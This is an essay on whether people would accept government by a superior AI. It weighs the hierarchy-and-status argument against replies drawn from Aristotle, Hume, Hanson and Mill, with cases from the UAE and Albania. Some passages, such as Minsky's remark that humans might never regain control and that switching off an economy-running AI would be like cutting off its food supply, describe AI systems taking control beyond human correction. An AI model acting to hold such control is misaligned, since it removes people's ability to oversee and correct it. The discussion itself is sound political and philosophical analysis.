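# Would people accept being governed by superior AI? The argument from hierarchy and status, and the replies to it

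## What it would mean to be governed by a machine

In government by artificial intelligence, a machine's decisions bind people on public or practical matters. The decisions may bind because a law gives them force, because the machine holds an office, or only because everyone has come to rely on them. In the fullest version, AI technocracy, an AI system makes the important political decisions on the ground that it is more competent than any person. No country is an AI technocracy, but several governments have given AI systems smaller roles. Since the 1860s, writers have asked whether people would welcome rule by machines that were clearly better than they are at running things.

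Much depends on how much authority the machine has. A person could sensibly be content to have a computer advise on a budget, yet be horrified to live under a budget that the computer set and nobody could change.

### Levels of delegation

At the lowest level, AI gives advice that people can ignore, as when a driver asks a phone for the fastest route and then takes the coast road instead. Cabinets have begun to use AI in a similar way. The United Arab Emirates launched an AI adviser for its Cabinet in September 2026, as Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). The adviser is meant to support decisions and speed up the study of projects, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*. In the same month, the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, held its first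 meeting with an "agentic" platform, meaning software that can carry out a multi-step task by itself. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), the tools shaped the discussion of major public programmes, but the Crown Prince approved the programmes.

At the next level up, AI shares the decision. Two friends planning a holiday might choose the hotels themselves and leave an AI assistant to pick and book the trains. Albania is a confusing political example, because its government has given an AI system, Diella, the title of minister. Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), a report by the Albanian broadcaster RTSH on 17 November 2026, covers Diella's presentation of a new system for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. In a speech included in the Media and Information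 Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026), Prime Minister Edi Rama said that Diella will oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. It will also draw on more than 40 public registers so that firms no longer have to collect their own paperwork. Rama stressed that humans will still make the decisions.

So Diella's title suggests far more authority than the plan gives it. Some critics doubt that the system was meant to govern anything. Sula, in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026), called it a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. Whether or not that charge is true, a machine's power is better judged by which decisions would be different without it than by its title.

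At the next level, AI decides and a human can veto. For example, a bank's fraud software blocks a card payment within a second, and the customer rings the bank to get it through. The political equivalent would be a tax office where software issues every assessment and an official can overturn any that a taxpayer contests. At the top level, AI decides with no appeal. A spam filter that deletes messages before anyone sees them works this way, since the recipient never learns there was anything to complain about. For a political example, we have to imagine an AI technocracy whose decisions on the national budget are final.

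Engineers have used graded scales like this one for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in the 1970s for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and notes that the car industry's levels of driving automation are now a basis for regulation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents by the role left to the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates them with a single request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and keeps the model and its tools the same at every level. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans the research and does the reading, and the user can comment or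 pause it but may have no way of taking over, while an observer can only watch.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the machine in this example never becomes more capable. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its designers make it consult someone before every step, while a limited one can run unsupervised on simple work. Similarly, a machine could outperform every minister in a government and still have no authority. If it ends up ruling, people either gave it that authority or failed to keep it for themselves, which raises the question of why they would.

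The engineering scales describe a machine and its user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever makes the initial request. They leave out the people who have to live with a government's decisions. A minister may keep complete control of an AI adviser while the family whose housing claim it assessed has no control over either of them. When someone promises that a human will hold the veto, it therefore matters whether that human is the official using the AI or someone affected by the decision.

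### Acceptance, acquiescence and legitimacy

Suppose a town hands control of its traffic, school places and building permits to an AI system, and nobody protests. The residents may approve of the arrangement, which is acceptance, or they may go along with it out of fear or habit, or because they see no alternative, which is acquiescence. The two can look identical from outside, but making refusal easy helps to tell them apart. An employee who follows a scheduling program because her manager insists on it has acquiesced. If she keeps using it after the manager drops the rule, she has probably accepted it, though she may just be continuing a habit that the rule created.

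An authority is legitimate if it is rightly in charge, though social scientists also call an authority legitimate if people believe it is rightly in charge. Football shows that legitimacy has little to do with being correct. Players who are sure that the referee has misjudged an offside still treat the decision as binding. If a spectator with sharper eyesight ran onto the pitch and began blowing a whistle, they would ignore him, even if he were right more often than the referee, because he lacks the referee's legitimacy.

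Modern states give power to people who know more than they do. Legislatures create expert agencies to regulate medicines or aircraft, and judges with less expertise review the agencies' work. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, treats this as the nearest precedent for giving governing tasks to AI. An agency knows more than the bodies above it and may drift from the goals they set, and administrative law has rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures keep the agency to those goals. Caputo acknowledges that the precedent has limits. People may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or tell whose interests those decisions serve, and delegation may weaken the legitimacy of the whole process.

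Whether people would accept rule by a superior machine is a separate question from whether they should. Answering the first means predicting human behaviour, which surveys, experiments and history can help with. The second is a moral question. Crowds have cheered for tyrants, and voters have thrown out governments that served them well, so answering one question does not settle the other. Writers on the subject often conflate the two, usually by describing how well a machine would rule and then assuming that people would welcome it.

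### Status, dominance and prestige

One answer to the question about behaviour rests on how people rank one another. Status is a person's rank in the eyes of others, and it brings deference and influence. In a meeting, for example, people interrupt those with higher status less often.

People gain status in two main ways. Dominance is rank that someone wins by force or threat, like the older boy who gets the back seat of the school bus because the younger children are afraid of him. Prestige is rank that others freely give to someone for skill or knowledge, as when the builders in a harbour listen to the best boatbuilder and copy her methods. Someone can have both. A surgeon may have a brilliant reputation and a frightening temper, and a junior doctor might struggle to say which of them keeps the operating theatre quiet. The difference is easier to see when the powerful person is gone. The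 younger children take the back seat as soon as the older boy is off sick, but the builders keep using the boatbuilder's methods after she retires.

The status gap is the perceived distance in rank between a leader and a follower. Because it depends on perception, ability alone doesn't create it. A chess grandmaster on a train is just another passenger until somebody recognises him. Ability and status can differ even more in machines. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone who has ever lived, but nobody defers to it about anything else. A machine with vastly superior abilities would therefore not automatically have much higher status than people. Something would have to turn its ability into status, and that step is easy to overlook.

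### From Butler to Minsky

The earliest well-known treatment of the question is Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press. It appeared under the pen name Cellarius on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler, who later became famous as a novelist, described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals, and he predicted that they would succeed humanity as the supreme creatures on earth. He argued that humans would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it, since people generally treat their animals kindly and machines would need humans to build and repair them.

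The fuller text in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* includes a passage on how people would feel about their successors. Machines would have no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience, and humans would "look up to them" as the height of everything the best and wisest person could aim at. This is prestige in the sense given above, and it comes close to an argument that people would follow machines out of admiration. But the letter ends in alarm (partly mock alarm, judging by the tone). Butler called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, humanity was already enslaved and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

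Butler returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a treatise against machines complains that many people "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future". These people expect to live better as domestic animals than they do in the wild, so their attitude is closer to what we would now call acceptance than to acquiescence. The treatise finds their approval shameful. Butler had taken a different view in an 1865 article, also reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, which argued that it was a mistake to think of machines as rivals. He described them as extra limbs, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people could own at once. People who think AI could not rule because it is a tool that enlarges human power are repeating this argument, which Butler made in reply to himself.

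A century later the question had moved from satire into computer science. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good expected that a machine with human-level intelligence could design a better one, and that science would then advance explosively. He thought such machines could make "useful political and economic suggestions", and would have to, if only to deal with the overpopulation and unemployment they would cause. Advice is the lowest level on the scale of delegation, but Good thought that even advice would have to be both sensible and delivered in "impressive status-acquiring boxes" to succeed. The remark is a joke, but it makes a serious point by treating competence and status as separate requirements. Good also hoped that there would eventually be a single machine under the control of the United Nations, and thought the American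 and Russian machines might bring about world government by deciding to merge. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, raised almost in passing the question of whether people would want to control superior machines. Arthur C. Clarke's *The Mind of the Machine*, a December 1968 Playboy essay, quotes him wondering whether people could keep some control over such machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke, a science-fiction writer, called that phrase ominous and complained that hardly anyone had studied the problem it raised. At the end of his essay, the machines leave for deep space, and the humans are not at all happy to be running their own affairs again.

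Minsky's most famous line on the subject is much darker. Once computers had control, he said, humans might never get it back: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The line comes from Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), a Life magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The AI researchers Darrach interviewed expected economic planners to gradually hand computers nearly complete control of the economy, because the work was growing too complex for people. They thought military commanders might follow for the sake of speed. Darrach asked why nobody could simply unplug a machine that misbehaved. Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy "is like cutting off its food supply". People would still have a veto, but using it would do them too much harm.

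Minsky's pets depend on luck, unlike Butler's horses and dogs, which could count on kind treatment because their masters needed them. Darrach also reported that Minsky's colleagues at MIT expected a machine more intelligent than people to severely shock humanity's sense of its own worth, even if no catastrophe followed.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Minsky told Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. He was wrong by decades, and so was Good. But by the end of 2026, AI systems do outperform leading experts at some very difficult work. In late 2020 the AI company DeepMind won CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, with AlphaFold, a system far more accurate than those of rival research groups. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical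 Olympiad problems, a level that most of the contestants, the best school-age mathematicians of their countries, did not reach.

Neither result shows that a machine could govern well. Experimenters can measure a protein to see whether a prediction was right, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line. A pension reform is much harder to check, because its effects take decades to appear and depend on how millions of people respond. Citizens also disagree about what a reform should achieve, and some of that disagreement would remain even if they knew exactly what its effects would be. Few people would choose the world's best mathematician as prime minister because of her mathematical work alone. Still, the idea of a machine that outperforms every human politician at much of a politician's work is no longer fanciful, and there are four competing positions on what people would do, or ought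 to do, if one existed.

According to the hierarchy-and-status argument, people accept leaders only from well above them in status, so they would accept a machine far above everyone. The usefulness objection is that people need to contribute and to strive, and would reject or be worse off under a ruler that made their efforts unnecessary. Others argue that ruling better does not by itself give anyone, human or machine, the right to rule. On the drift view, authority will pass to machines gradually through many small acts of reliance, so people will never face a choice about whether to accept machine rule.

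## The argument that people follow those far above them

Plenty of people who would follow a famous surgeon's instructions without a second thought find it hard to take orders from a colleague who won a promotion last week. The colleague may be good at the job, but on Friday he was an equal and on Monday he is in charge. The hierarchy-and-status argument extends this observation to machines. In its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

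1. People willingly accept a leader only if they see that leader as well above them in status.
2. A machine that far outperformed every human would be well above everyone in status.
3. Therefore, people would willingly accept such a machine as their leader.

If the argument is right, a machine's huge advantage over people would make its rule easier to accept, and human politicians struggle partly because they are so much like their voters. Many people assume the opposite, that the more a machine outclassed us, the harder we would find it to live under.

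These steps are a reconstruction and don't seem to have a standard source. Good came close to the argument with his joke about status-acquiring boxes, but he didn't claim that a wide gap would make people obey. The chapter summaries in McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, cover the field's fiercest critics and whether anyone should build such machines, but not this argument. In *The effects of an ultra intelligent entity on human social hierarchies* (2021), a forum user called Alex_Krycek imagined an ultra-intelligent being appearing overnight, and thought that people might recognise only the AI as their sovereign, even if it was just there to help. He treated this as a danger to social order but didn't explain why people would transfer their loyalty. The reasons have to come from older writers, most of whom were thinking about generals, kings and gods.

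### Envy between near equals

The first premise draws on Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which defines envy as pain at the good fortune of people we regard as our equals. Aristotle says we envy those near us in age, place or reputation, and our competitors most of all, hence the saying "potter against potter". He says we don't compete with the dead, with people at the far end of the Mediterranean, or with those we take to be "far below us or far above us". He adds that this distance may exist in our own opinion or in other people's, so, like the status gap, it is a matter of perceived rank.

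Some two thousand years later, David Hume tried to explain why in *Of malice and envy*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He thought that people judge nearly everything by comparison, including their own lives, so someone else's success makes theirs look smaller. But he observed that people envy those far above them less than those just above them. A common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general, and hack writers are less jealous of an eminent author than the author's closer rivals are. Hume's explanation was that a very large difference "cuts off the relation" between two people in the mind, so the soldier doesn't compare his career with the general's and doesn't resent the general's success.

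The American psychologist Leon Festinger turned the idea into a testable hypothesis in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954). He argued that people want to know how good they are at things and compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure. The tendency to compare weakens as the difference in ability grows, so a beginner at chess compares herself with other beginners, not masters.

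Festinger's theory is hard to apply to government because it treats abilities and opinions differently, and governing involves both. He thought that people usually stop comparing abilities without ill feeling. But when they stop comparing opinions with someone because that person's views are too far from their own, he expected them to become hostile or to run the person down. A machine could be so much better than treasury officials at forecasting tax revenue that they felt no rivalry with it, and its opinions about how to spend the revenue could still infuriate much of the public.

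People do seem to stop comparing themselves with machines that far surpass them. Clarke predicted in a 1968 Playboy essay that once all the chess grandmasters were electronic, humans would set up new categories and play among themselves, and human players still hold their own world championship. He also remarked that people by then would think John Henry, the railway worker in an American ballad who races a steam-powered machine, crazy rather than heroic. The race only made sense while the man and the machine were close enough for either to win. Clarke wrote that it had taken people "several painful centuries" to stop being upset that machines were stronger and faster than they were. But neither a chess program nor a steam drill gives anyone orders, so these cases support the claim about envy without showing whether people would obey.

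### Deference to the greatly superior

People who feel no envy have one less reason to resist a leader, but they still need a reason to follow. Aristotle thought that great enough superiority would provide one. In the *Politics*, he considered a man so outstanding in virtue and political ability that he would be like a god among the rest of the city. Banishing him would be wrong, and ruling over him would be as absurd as claiming to rule over Zeus, so the natural course was for everyone to obey him gladly and make him king for life. Because they would obey gladly, they would be accepting his rule and not just acquiescing in it. Aristotle later added that if some people surpassed the rest as gods and heroes do, and their subjects could plainly see it, it would be better for them to rule permanently. But he thought such people were hard to find, so citizens should take turns ruling. According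 to the hierarchy-and-status argument, an AI could have the superiority that Aristotle thought was so rare in people.

However, Aristotle was mostly describing what would be right, and in his examples people removed outstanding individuals rather than following them. Greek democracies used ostracism, a vote to banish a citizen for a fixed period, against people who seemed too powerful. In the legend of the Argonauts, the crew left Heracles behind because he was so much greater than the other sailors. A defender of the argument can reply that real victims of ostracism owed their power to money and friends, and were far from godlike. That may be true, but a defender can explain away any failure by saying that the gap was too small. Testing the argument requires an independent way to tell how wide the gap has to be.

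Plato went further than Aristotle and imagined a different species ruling humans. In his *Laws*, a visitor from Athens tells a myth about the age of the god Cronus, who knew that no human could hold absolute power without becoming arrogant and unjust. Cronus therefore appointed spirits, who were better and more divine than humans, to rule human cities, just as people look after their own flocks and don't put goats in charge of goats. Under the spirits, humans lived in peace and were happy. The myth closely resembles modern hopes for a benevolent AI, but the comparison with livestock is a poor guide to whether people would accept such rule, because livestock aren't asked for their consent. Plato's visitor concludes that cities should imitate that age by obeying law, which he regards as the work of reason, rather than wait for the spirits to come back.

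*The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, is the standard modern account of why people defer to each other without being forced. Humans learn much of what they know by copying, so they benefit from being near highly skilled people. Skilled people have limited time, and learners compete for it by offering praise, favours and attention. Newcomers who can't yet judge skill look for whoever already has a crowd of admirers. The result is prestige, and people seek out those who have it but avoid bullies.

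Henrich and Gil-White also noted that prestige carries over from one field to another. People listen to an admired hunter on matters that have little to do with hunting. In 1952 the Israeli government offered Albert Einstein the country's presidency, a largely ceremonial post, although he had never held political office. He declined, saying that he lacked the aptitude for dealing with people. The hierarchy-and-status argument depends on a similar effect, because a machine would probably first become famous for science or medicine, and people would then have to extend their admiration to its views on subjects such as pensions.

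### Submission disguised as admiration

In *Status Explains Lots*, the economist Robin Hanson used the same distinction between dominance and prestige to explain why people put up with so much authority. He argued that humans hate domination even more than other apes do, and pointed to forager bands that joined forces against anyone who tried to boss them about. Yet modern workers accept detailed orders and constant ranking. Hanson's explanation is that when a boss has prestige, employees have an excuse to obey, because they can tell themselves that they follow her out of admiration, not because she could fire them. This would explain why firms pay extra for managers who are tall, articulate and well educated, even when those qualities do little to improve their decisions.

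Hanson thinks politics works the same way. People throughout history tended to believe their own king was noble and neighbouring kings were tyrants. More generally, he suspects that people have a hidden inclination to submit, which they deny because they disapprove of domination. If he is right, a vastly superior machine might give them an ideal excuse to submit, because nobody needs to feel humiliated by following something that is better at governing than any human has ever been.

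Hanson's account fits many familiar facts, but it's suspiciously flexible. If people obey an impressive boss, he can say that she gave them an excuse to obey, and if they rebel, he can say that the excuse stopped working. His evidence in the essay is mostly everyday observation, plus two Twitter polls in which respondents rated teachers as more impressive than their job supervisors. Experiments by Justin Friesen at the University of Waterloo provide firmer evidence that people sometimes want hierarchy. When Friesen threatened people's sense of control, they liked hierarchies more, and found careers that reinforce hierarchy more appealing even when the jobs were low in status. But he traced the attraction to structure, because people who lacked control found a hierarchy unappealing when he described it as unstructured. So a frightened public might welcome a machine government because it was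 orderly, whatever its rank.

People's willingness to submit may also depend less on how far the ruler is above them than on who else has to submit. In a comment on the blog post *Robin Hanson on Dominance vs. Prestige* (2021), a reader called David suggested that one part of society is often eager to give prestige to whoever will dominate another part, and admitted to wanting this himself. An AI that treated every faction alike would not satisfy this desire, but one that belonged to a party might be very popular with half the country.

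### A wide gap may not be enough

Even if the history and psychology are right, the argument as stated is invalid. Its first premise is that people accept leaders *only* from well above them, which makes a wide gap necessary for acceptance, but the conclusion requires the gap to be sufficient. A pool may hire only lifeguards who can swim, but that doesn't mean it will hire everyone who can swim. Similarly, people might reject every leader who isn't far above them and also most of those who are.

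To repair the argument, we need to add the premise that people will accept a leader who is far enough above them in status. This is a much stronger claim than the original. A financier may be far above his clients in skill and reputation, but they will leave him once they learn that he's working for someone else. People also want to know whether a leader is on their side, and a machine's superiority doesn't show that it is. A weaker premise, that people will accept a far superior leader whom they also trust, is more believable. But acceptance would then depend largely on trust, and a defender of machine rule would have to explain where that trust comes from.

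Aristotle's and Hume's remarks on envy can't provide the missing premise, because they explain why people don't resent certain superiors but not why people would obey them. Aristotle's list of people we don't compete with includes the inhabitants of the distant Pillars of Hercules, but Athenians didn't obey them. Hume's soldier does obey his general, but armies punish soldiers who don't, so we can't tell from his obedience whether he accepts the general or merely acquiesces.

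Henrich and Gil-White's theory gives people only a limited reason to defer, because prestige rests on deference that people can withdraw. Apprentices who stop learning from a master can find another one, and a patient who admires her surgeon can still refuse the operation. On the scale of delegation, this authority is close to advice, or to decisions that a person can veto. When people cannot appeal a machine's decisions, they can no longer withdraw their deference in any way that matters, and the machine's prestige has become something closer to dominance. The repaired argument therefore supports the lower levels of delegation better than the top one, which is what most people mean by rule by AI.

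### How ability becomes status

According to the second premise, a machine's ability would give it status, but a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic and has none. Whether people would give status to a more capable machine depends on why they give it to each other.

Henrich and Gil-White proposed that people defer to experts in exchange for a chance to learn from them. If so, a superintelligent machine is an unlikely candidate for prestige, because a learner gains little from watching an expert whose reasoning she can't follow. Aristotle made a related point about emulation, the wish to match someone else's achievements, which he contrasted with envy. He said people feel it towards "persons whose nature is like our own", over goods that they could acquire themselves, so few people will feel it towards a machine. The exchange that Henrich and Gil-White described also disappears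 if the machine can talk to a billion people at once, because nobody has to flatter it to get its attention.

Because people tend to follow the crowd, an AI could still gain prestige among those who have never tested it. Someone who can't judge whether an AI gives good legal advice can see that her friends and her lawyer all use it, and she might think well of it for that reason, as people do of a restaurant with a queue outside.

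Gladden noted in *The Social Robot as 'Charismatic Leader'* (2014) that people also readily form social relations with computers as though the computers were human, and that in many ways they already obey machines. His example is the automated voice that tells passengers to step away from the subway doors. This is a poor example of deference to status, since the passengers obey because they know the doors are about to close, not because they admire the voice.

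The subway voice is also a problem for the first premise. People can do what a machine tells them because it's convenient or usually right, without seeing it as their superior. Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Fortune, 1964) described a fear that the computer's "neat, clean decisions" would tempt people into giving up their duty to make important decisions themselves, including moral and social ones. That fear doesn't involve status. A cabinet could let a machine set its budget because the machine's budgets always balance, while the ministers still thought of it as just a tool. In that case, the hierarchy-and-status argument would reach a roughly true conclusion but give the wrong explanation for it.

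When a machine designs a successful drug, people may admire the company that built it, or the scientist who asked it the right question, rather than the machine itself. If the prestige goes to the company's executives, voters may come to see the machine's rule as rule by those executives. Because the executives are human, they are open to the envy that rule by a machine was supposed to prevent.

### A ruler outside the human ranking

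A machine may not belong on the human scale of status at all, though the argument so far has assumed that it would rank far above everyone on it. Hume observed that objects look large or small only beside others of their kind. A big Flemish horse makes a Welsh pony look smaller, but a mountain doesn't change how big either one looks. Among people, too, closeness in merit isn't enough to cause envy. A poet seldom envies a philosopher, or even a poet from another country or age.

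If people saw a governing machine as they see the mountain, the second premise would be false. The machine would have no status of the relevant kind, so it couldn't have far higher status than anyone, and an argument about how people treat their superiors wouldn't apply to it. But people might accept the machine for that reason, because submitting to it wouldn't mean losing to anyone. Hume repeated historians' remark that parties in a civil war will call in a foreign enemy rather than submit to their fellow citizens. He explained that superiority is most painful when the superior person is also closely related to us in other ways, so people look for a ruler with whom they have less in common.

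Many medieval Italian cities regularly hired, for a short term, a *podestà*, a chief magistrate from another city, because the leading families would not trust one of their own with the job. The podestà was useful because he was an outsider who would soon leave, and he was not far above the citizens in ability or rank. His example supports the idea that people might accept a machine, but it counts against the premise that they accept leaders only from well above them. The cities also chose the podestà, limited his term and often investigated his conduct before he left, and such control might be impossible with a superintelligence.

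Wisdom of Crowds' *The People v the Oracle* compares a future in which people "trust the machine" to the ancient practice of consulting an oracle before a major decision. An oracle had no army and no claim to the throne, so a king could take its advice without promoting a rival. Hanson observed that leaders often ignore good advice when rivals give it in public, because accepting it looks like submission. They might find the same advice easier to take from a machine. In the 2021 forum thread, a user called Prometheus said that most religions already assume that humans are not, on some level, in control.

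There is also evidence that people place a machine in the human ranking even when asked not to. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became famous for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, was promoting an idea he called the Sysop, short for system operator. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) describes it as a proposed superintelligence with absolute control that would keep humanity safe and prevent rogue AIs. Yudkowsky discussed it with the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts who were more open to strange futures than almost anyone, and many of them disliked it intensely.

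Yudkowsky, in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001), said he was giving up on the Sysop because he couldn't explain it to a "substantial minority of human beings". They kept picturing an extreme version of a tribal chief, who would grant favours selectively or meddle for fun. In another message from the same thread, he argued that a nonhuman mind with no wish to interfere could be as impartial as a law of physics, but that people instinctively conclude "this mind will boss me around". He thought people would be more comfortable with Gordon Worley's rival "Unix" scenario, in which the same protections would be rules built into reality, with no conscious mind behind them.

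This was an argument among a few people on a mailing list, and Extropians were already unusually suspicious of government. Even so, the exchange counts against the hierarchy-and-status argument. The critics imagined the machine at the very top of the human ranking, as the argument requires, and found it repellent. Worley's version suggests that people might more easily accept a ruler they don't see as a person.

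An earlier exchange suggests a different basis for accepting the Sysop. A correspondent, den Otter, asked how the public would react if a government proposed chip implants to stop people from harming each other, and whether greater intelligence would make such coercion acceptable. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) that the scheme would be unacceptable if humans ran it, because humans evolved to be corruptible. The machine's right to decide would rest on reasoning that anyone smart enough would agree with, and would be "not a matter of social dominance". This is close to Plato's reason for preferring spirits to kings, and it has little to do with rank. People who accepted a machine because they thought it incorruptible would presumably reject it after its first scandal, however intelligent it was.

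Outsiders also don't always get the welcome that Hume described. In *Status Explains Lots*, Hanson claimed that most poor nations would be richer if they had long ago let a rich nation rewrite their laws and customs, and that they refused out of pride. He gave no data, and colonial subjects had better reasons than pride for distrusting foreign rulers. But people do often fight outsiders who arrive uninvited, whereas Hume's factions invited the foreigner in, each hoping to benefit at the other's expense.

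### Three candidates for the same job

Suppose a county employs ten planners to decide which roads to repair, and wants to give someone the final say. One candidate is Anna, who has worked on the team for six years and makes slightly better choices than the other planners. Another is a renowned engineer whose textbook the planners all studied. The last is a machine that predicts far more accurately than the engineer where each road will fail.

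According to the hierarchy-and-status argument, Anna will have the hardest time. Her colleagues compare themselves with her every day, several believe they deserved the job, and her advantage is small enough to dispute. They won't see the engineer as a rival, and her reputation gives them a respectable reason to do what she says. The machine exceeds the planners' ability by the most, so they would accept it most readily if ability automatically brought status. Because it doesn't, the engineer could easily be more popular than a machine that outperforms her, since the planners already know who she is and she can explain her decisions over lunch.

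Real machines don't usually arrive with such a large lead. Suppose instead that the county buys an early version that is worse than every planner and improves each year. At first the planners make fun of it. Then it overtakes the weakest planner, then Anna, and eventually the engineer. If envy falls mainly on near equals, resistance should be greatest when the machine is only slightly ahead, and should fade as its lead grows.

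Hume's account suggests that this period could be especially bitter. He described a separate kind of envy that people feel when their inferiors approach or overtake them, because they compare the inferior's new position both with their own and with the inferior's old one. Aristotle noticed that people resent those who quickly acquire what they took a long time to get, or still lack. A program that learns in a month what took Anna six years fits both descriptions. Unlike a mountain or an oracle, it also competes with the planners for the same work, as one potter does with another.

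The prediction applies to each person separately. The weakest road planner should be angriest in the year when the machine passes him, while better planners still don't take it seriously. Residents who have never planned a road have no such year, since both the planners and the machine know far more about roads than they do. If rivalry is the main cause of resistance, professionals should therefore object more than the public does, and different professions should object at different times. A politician might support AI in medicine but find serious problems with it once it begins to write better policy than he does.

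In *A Culture of Dignity* (2013), the physicist Robert Fuller expected people to come to accept thinking machines after "a few final displays of vanity", much as parents reluctantly come to accept advice. But in a dialogue he wrote between a man named Bob and a robot named Rob, Bob says that humans had thought of themselves as "Top Dogs" and doubts that they will be content to take second place. Rob answers that the robots' way of doing things has no "somebodies or nobodies". That may well be true of the robots, but it doesn't resolve Bob's objection, because he still ranks people and he has to accept the arrangement.

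If resistance fades as the machine's advantage grows, that would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because ordinary prudence could produce the same pattern. The county gains very little by giving up control to a machine that is 1% better than Anna, and the 1% might be a measurement error. As the advantage becomes larger and clearer, handing over the decision makes more sense, even to people who feel no envy. The two explanations predict different reactions when the machine goes from slightly worse than the planners to slightly better. The planners should object more if they feel rivalry, but a little less if they are only being prudent.

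Fear could make the prediction wrong when the machine is far ahead of people. Den Otter objected to the Sysop because he thought being completely at someone's mercy is never a good idea, and the further ahead a machine is, the more completely people are at its mercy. A planner can catch Anna's mistakes and complain about her to the county. He could do neither with a machine whose reasoning was beyond him and whose decisions were final. Rivalry should fade as the gap widens, while this kind of fear should grow, and nothing in Aristotle, Hume or Festinger indicates which would change faster. If the planners resist out of fear, their resistance would keep rising long after they had stopped comparing themselves with the machine.

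## The reply that people need to be useful and to strive

A road planner may resent the county's AI even if he neither envies nor fears it. Once the AI makes the final decisions, his work no longer affects the roads, though he has spent twenty years learning to plan them. According to the usefulness objection, everyone whose efforts a better ruler would make unnecessary has the same complaint, even if the ruler is kind, honest and right about everything.

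### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill attacked what he called a common saying, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He granted for the sake of argument that such a ruler would make good laws, appoint the best people and run every department well, but he said this was a great deal to grant. The despot would have to be "all-seeing", with accurate knowledge of every branch of administration in every district, and would have only twenty-four hours a day to attend to it all. An AI could come much closer to this, because copies of it could read the files of every district office at once.

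Mill's main argument applies even to a despot of "superhuman mental activity" who manages all of a people's affairs. He thought most people think hard about a subject only when they expect to put their conclusions to practical use. Under a despot, their conclusions about public affairs have no effect, so everyone except a few scholars and officials stops drawing any. They end up knowing politics only as someone who has never used a saw knows carpentry. Their sympathies also narrow, because people who do nothing for their country soon stop caring about it. They then concern themselves only with making money and decorating their private lives.

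All of this can happen without cruelty. Mill thought people give up more readily when they are certain their efforts will achieve nothing than when someone discourages them. He suspected that the best despots often interfere the most. A bad despot may leave his subjects alone once he has satisfied his own appetites, but a good one insists on making them do their own business in a better way than they know. Mill's example was Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, whose regulations fixed the processes French manufacturers had to use. He concluded that in a reasonably advanced country a good despotism is more harmful than a bad one. He believed the mild rule of Augustus weakened the Romans' spirit so much that they did not rebel against Tiberius, who was far worse.

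This mechanism is plausible, but Mill's evidence for it is poor. Besides Rome, he relied on contrasts between the energetic English and Americans and the supposedly passive and envious "Orientals" and southern Europeans. These contrasts mostly reflect Victorian prejudice, not the effects of despotism. His remarks on juries are more useful. He thought that jury service and parish offices widened the minds of lower-middle-class Englishmen who otherwise spent their lives copying documents or selling goods over a counter. If that is right, a small amount of public responsibility does people a lot of good, and an AI could take over most of government while still leaving them that responsibility.

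One reply to Mill is that people can lead active lives without having a say in government. A woman could still run a bakery, bring up three children and coach a football team. Mill admitted that everyday life would keep people's minds working to some extent, though within a narrow range. Most citizens of democracies don't have much say at present either. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Dunbar's Function* (2008) that people in a large country live under laws they didn't make and can't talk to whoever made them, while even children can talk to their tyrants. A machine ruler might do better than a president here, since it could hear out every citizen.

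Mill could answer that a democratic citizen who cares enough can join a campaign or stand for office, and that the few who do keep the rest interested. Even so, the objection is much stronger for some people than for others. Under AI government, councillors, civil servants, activists and road planners would lose the work that makes them useful. The baker would lose hers only if machines also took over baking, which could happen whether or not AI governed.

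### Refusing the ruler or suffering under it

Mill made two different predictions about how people would respond to a good despot. In one passage, he describes a nation that consents to the "abdication of their own energies". Their acceptance of the despot is part of what has gone wrong with them. Elsewhere he predicts that people whom a despot really educated would want to control their own actions, and would probably demand to. He noted that Jesuits had taught the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, and that even a Jesuit education gave them an appetite for freedom.

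The usefulness objection therefore has two versions. In the refusal version, people would reject or overthrow a superior ruler, while in the harm version they would accept it and be worse off. Only the refusal version contradicts the hierarchy-and-status argument, which concludes that people would willingly accept a machine far above them. Someone who believes both that argument and the harm version could oppose AI rule because she expects people to follow such an impressive machine gladly and be harmed by it.

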